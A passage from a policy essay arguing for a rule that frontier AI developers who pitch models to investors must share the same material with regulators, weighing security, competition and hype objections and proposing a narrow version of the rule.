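The rule would take little extra work to follow, because the developer has already prepared the material. It would also be faster than a quarterly schedule, under which the regulator waits 45 days on average to hear about a new model. The rule would eliminate that wait whenever the developer was raising money. And a developer that has shown a model to twelve firms would struggle to argue that one official with a security clearance can't be trusted to hear about it.

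Showing regulators the same presentations as investors might also make pitches more honest. A developer wants investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless, which is hard to achieve when both see the same material. But developers might respond by making their presentations vague enough to suit both audiences, which would leave investors worse informed without helping regulators.

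Security is a reasonable objection to telling governments, but the expected cost looks small if companies leave training methods out of what they report. Suppose ten officials learn of a model three months before its release, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it. That adds about a 2.5% chance of a leak. In the earlier example, leaking a few sample outputs cost $10 billion, so the expected cost of telling the officials would be about $250 million, compared with the $9 billion the owners saved by showing those outputs to investors. A foreign intelligence service might also break into the regulator's files, which would hold many companies' secrets in one place. Reporting to evaluators who already work inside the company avoids most of these risks, since nobody new learns anything.

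The competition objection is harder to answer. The rule applies only when a developer shows its model to outsiders, so it would burden companies that need to raise money more than those that can pay for research from other profits. Google could develop a dangerous model partly with advertising revenue and never trigger the rule, while a startup raising $500 million would have to report. A leaked report could also make rivals speed up, a danger that Charnock and colleagues raise about disclosing a shift of computing power to internal use.

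Hype could also undermine the rule. Sceptical participants told Field and colleagues that frontier labs have an incentive to exaggerate their capabilities because they depend on investors. A regulator that received every pitch would collect many flattering benchmarks and might overreact to a model whose abilities had been exaggerated. A developer could also advertise that its model was powerful enough to require a government filing. The law could forbid developers from mentioning the filing in a pitch and require them to include the full list of tests in it, including failures.

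A narrow version of the rule is probably worth trying. Developers with embedded evaluators would report to them, and other developers to a state office. The reports would leave out training methods. An evaluator who saw a serious danger would need a legal right to tell the regulator, even if the contract with the developer prohibited it. The regulator could publish a summary when the model came out, or after six months if it didn't, so that the public would eventually be told.

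Even so, the rule would do little about the most worrying case, a company that no longer needs outside money and uses its best model only for its own research. Only a duty to report internal use, whether or not investors have seen the model, would cover that company. California and New York have such a duty, and extending it to low-revenue labs and efficiently trained models would probably do more good than the equal-reporting rule.
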